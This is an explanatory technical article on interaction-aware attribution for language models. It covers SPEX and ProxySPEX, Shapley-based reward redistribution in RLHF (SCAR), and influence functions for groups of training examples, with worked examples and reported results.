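Suppose a film review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". An additive attribution gives "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, so a reader can't tell that the praise depends on the two words together. Older interaction methods score every possible group of words up to a chosen size. A 1,000-word text has about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 8 trillion groups of five. Benchmarks for these methods stopped at about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that handles about 1,000.

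SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) hides random-looking subsets of the words, records the model's output each time, and fits a function of the form

output(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T),

where S is the set of words left visible and the sum covers sets of words T. Each coefficient F(T) counts positively if an even number of T's members are visible and negatively if an odd number are. An additive model has coefficients only for single words, plus a constant.

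Unlike Shapley values, these coefficients can distinguish a prompt that needs two phrases to get a harmful answer from one in which either phrase is enough. The single-phrase coefficients are −1/4 in both cases, but the pair's coefficient is +1/4 when both phrases are necessary and −1/4 when either is enough. Shapley values depend only on the coefficients of sets with an odd number of members, so the pair's coefficient doesn't affect them.

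SPEX avoids trying every set by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the subsets of visible words so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and it can measure only the sum of each bin. If a bin contains one large coefficient, SPEX can identify the set it belongs to by switching chosen words between hidden and visible. Each switch flips the coefficient's sign if the set contains an odd number of the switched words. An error-correcting code recovers the set from the resulting pattern of signs, even if noise has made some of them wrong. SPEX then subtracts that coefficient from the other bins and repeats the process, because the subtraction may leave another bin with only one large coefficient.

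### How much better the reconstructions are

Kang and colleagues tested the fitted functions on new random subsets of the input, using film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than additive attributions did. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average output.

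The method needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using a second regularity, which is that large interactions usually come with large coefficients for their subsets. In a film-review task and an image-captioning task, removing one member from a set with a large coefficient left another set with a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which are good at finding such nested patterns, to the model's outputs and then extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of using all of them.

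On four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO, an additive regression fitted to the same runs. If these are relative improvements, LASSO still achieved 80% to 87% of ProxySPEX's score. More runs improved ProxySPEX but not LASSO, as we would expect if LASSO's remaining error comes from interactions. SHAP did much worse than LASSO, with an R² below zero in some tests, partly because the test inputs had about half their words hidden and SHAP is exact only for the complete and empty inputs.

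Allowing for interactions can also make the results worse if there isn't enough data. With the smaller number of runs that suited ProxySPEX, SPEX beat LASSO at identifying influential inputs only on film reviews. ProxySPEX's trees do poorly when an interaction has a large coefficient but none of its subsets do. For example, if either of two phrases in a prompt triggers a harmful answer but both together don't, the only non-zero coefficient apart from the constant is the one for the pair.

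*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a successor, ProxySHAP, that calculates interaction scores directly from the trees. ProxySPEX discards small coefficients first. Keeping more of them brings its results closer to ProxySHAP's but requires much more computation. All these methods depend on sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that interactions in language models are highly sparse, but an exact calculation still takes exponential time in the worst case.

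### What the interactions explain

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which removes any reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the most blame to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that these two words interacted harmfully with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

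In another example, the answer to a question depended on three of 128 sentences. SPEX's strongest three-way interaction contained exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators only listed the sentences and did not indicate how they combine. The match is therefore good evidence that SPEX found the relevant text, but weaker evidence that it found the right interaction.

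### Spreading a reward over a response

In RLHF, the reward model usually scores a response only when it is complete, so the language model gets little information about which parts contributed to the score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the score among parts of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. To value a set of parts, SCAR blanks out the rest of the response and runs the reward model on what remains. It then gives the language model each part's share as a reward at the point where that part ends.

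Cao and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. If the response has score r and its parts have shares φ₁, …, φₙ, the total reward changes by

(φ₁ + … + φₙ) − r = 0.

Every response therefore has the same total as before, including the KL penalty, which SCAR does not change. Every policy's expected total is also unchanged, so the best policy stays the same.

The proof requires only that the shares sum to the score, so it holds even if the parts interact or the reward model doesn't give sensible scores to text with gaps in it. Errors in those scores move credit from one part to another without changing the total. The proof also holds for Owen values, which SCAR uses as an approximation to save computation, because they too sum to the full score.

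Training on shares that don't sum to the score can change which response is best. Suppose one response scores 1 but would score 0 if any of its three parts were missing, and another scores 0.8 because of a single part. Banzhaf values would total only 0.75 for the first response and 0.8 for the second, so training on them would favour the worse response. SCAR avoids this problem because its shares sum to the score, even when the reward is far from additive.

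### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that each token gets useful credit, since it would hold just as well if the whole score went to the first token or were divided at random. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* that additive attributions in general preserve the best policy, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee better results from training.

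Shapley shares can even mislead the training algorithm. PPO, the algorithm in both sets of experiments, normally judges a choice by the rewards that come after it. But under SCAR, the share paid for an early sentence depends on what the model writes later. Suppose a model has written one sentence and can continue in two ways:

- Continuation A completes the first sentence's argument. Together they score 1, but neither is worth anything alone, so each gets 0.5.
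- Continuation B scores 0.8 with or without the first sentence, so it gets 0.8 and the first sentence gets 0.

The total reward is higher for A (1 versus 0.8), but the reward received after the choice is higher for B (0.8 versus 0.5). The best policy still chooses A, as the theorem guarantees, but an algorithm that uses only later rewards would learn to choose B. Nobody has measured how often this happens in practice.

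Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the shares often help anyway. The table gives average reward model scores on test prompts.

| Task and language model | Score paid at the end | Score divided evenly over tokens | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

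All three methods have the same best policy, so the differences come from how well training approached it. Dividing the score evenly made the helpful answers worse than giving it all at the end did. Language models acting as judges also rated SCAR's output above that of ordinary RLHF in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for helpful answers. Calculating shares for phrases instead of single tokens gave similar rewards on summaries and cut the computing time for 1,000 training steps from 48 GPU-hours to 7.

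Koo and colleagues had less success with SHAP scores. On helpful answers, also with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the average reward was 5.91 when SHAP scores were used to divide the reward and 5.94 when it was all given at the end. However, the SHAP version won 54.0% of comparisons against the model from before RLHF, compared with 48.7% for the other version. On a second dataset, SHAP raised the reward slightly but lowered the win rate. Both SCAR and Koo and colleagues' method preserve the total reward, but the latter converts SHAP scores into positive fractions of it, so unlike SCAR it can't penalize a bad phrase in a good response. This may explain some of the difference in their results.

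### Influence functions

Developers who find a harmful behavior in a model may want to know which training examples caused it. They can test an example directly by removing it, retraining the model and measuring the change, but repeating this for every example would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining.

They make two linear approximations. The first considers a tiny reduction in the example's weight during training, works out how the trained parameters would move, and extrapolates to removing the example completely. For a dataset of N examples, the estimated shift in the parameters is u/N, with

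u = H⁻¹∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. The second approximation treats the quantity of interest f, such as the loss on a test question, as linear in the parameters. The estimated effect of removing the example is therefore ∇f · u/N. For a group of examples, the standard method adds up the individual estimates.

### Two copies of the same example

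Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is also its prediction. The training data are n copies of an example whose correct answer is 1. Training minimizes the sum of ½(θ − 1)² over the copies, plus a penalty of ½θ² that pulls the prediction towards zero. This gives θ = n/(n + 1), so the prediction is 0 without data, 1/2 with one copy and 2/3 with two.

| Change | Exact effects of one copy, summed | Influence estimates, summed | True joint effect |
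|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both copies | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.67 |
| Add both copies to an empty dataset | +1.00 | +2.00 | +0.67 |

If a training set contains two copies of an example, removing one has little effect because the other remains, so the sum of their individual effects underestimates the effect of removing both. When adding data, the first copy has most of the effect, so the sum overestimates the joint effect. The sum is wrong even when each copy's effect is measured exactly by retraining, so better estimates for single examples wouldn't solve the problem. Linear extrapolation then makes the error larger.

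Summed influences can still be useful for ranking groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested logistic regression and similar linear classifiers on five datasets. Koh and colleagues built groups of similar or influential examples, containing up to a quarter of the training data, and retrained without each group. The estimates were often far too small, but their rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The paper also gives counterexamples, so a high correlation isn't guaranteed for other data.

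### Adding interactions between examples

The correlation is much weaker in some neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues tested groups of very similar examples across six combinations of dataset and model in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026). The rank correlation between summed influences and true effects ranged from strong to almost zero.

Their correction keeps the first linear approximation and replaces the second with one that includes the curvature of f, which adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. In classification, two similar examples are usually redundant if they have the same label, but they help the model more together than separately if their labels differ. The correction improved the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67.

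The correction can't remove the whole error, because it still adds up the parameter shifts. If f is the loss ½(θ − 1)² in the example with two copies, removing both copies raises the loss by 0.44. The standard estimate of this increase is 0.07 and the corrected estimate is 0.10. This is an extreme case, since the two copies are the entire dataset.

Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of about 270,000 examples, fine-tuned the model on them and tested it.

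| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | Grade-school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| Highest individual influence | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| LESS | 61.17 | 41.83 |
| With interactions | 66.85 | 52.69 |

The second and fourth methods differ only in the interaction term, so ignoring interactions lowered the score by 9.5 points on average and made selection worse than random. In smaller experiments on handwritten digits, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, and including the interaction term prevented this. LESS also selects examples by their individual scores, but it uses the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores the gradients' length. It regained some of the lost points without modelling interactions. On GSM8K, choosing examples that resembled the test questions scored 58.44, higher than any of these methods.

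### Do influence scores find the relevant data?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that taught a model something. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the sentences got right and calculated which training sentences most influenced the answers. To isolate the pattern or fact, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one.

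With the best of three approximations to H, up to 86% of the top ten sentences for phrases such as "there are few" contained the relevant grammatical pattern. The share was at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% in one dataset and 26% in another. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than influence functions on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns.

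Many of the sentences that didn't count as hits were still related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy by only three to four percentage points overall, which is also less than one might expect.

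Sindlinger and colleagues scored sentences one at a time, so their results don't show how much of the error comes from adding scores. Interactions between sentences could still have lowered the individual scores. Retraining showed that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but if many of them teach the same thing, each could have little influence alone, like the two copies above. The approximation to H, the use of a single training run and the definition of a relevant sentence may also have lowered the scores.

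### The total and the parts

If we divide the credit between the two copies by Shapley value, each gets 1/3. These shares add up to the prediction of 2/3, but deleting one copy lowers the prediction by only 1/6, half its share. Influence scores need not add up to the prediction, and here they total 2/9.

SCAR needs scores that add up to the correct total to keep the objective unchanged, and Shapley values meet that requirement. However, Shapley values don't predict the effect of deleting part of a prompt or dataset. SPEX comes closer to predicting this effect, and researchers can test its predictions on combinations of words that weren't used to fit it. Each test takes one run of the model for a prompt but a new training run for training data, so researchers have mostly checked group influence on small models.
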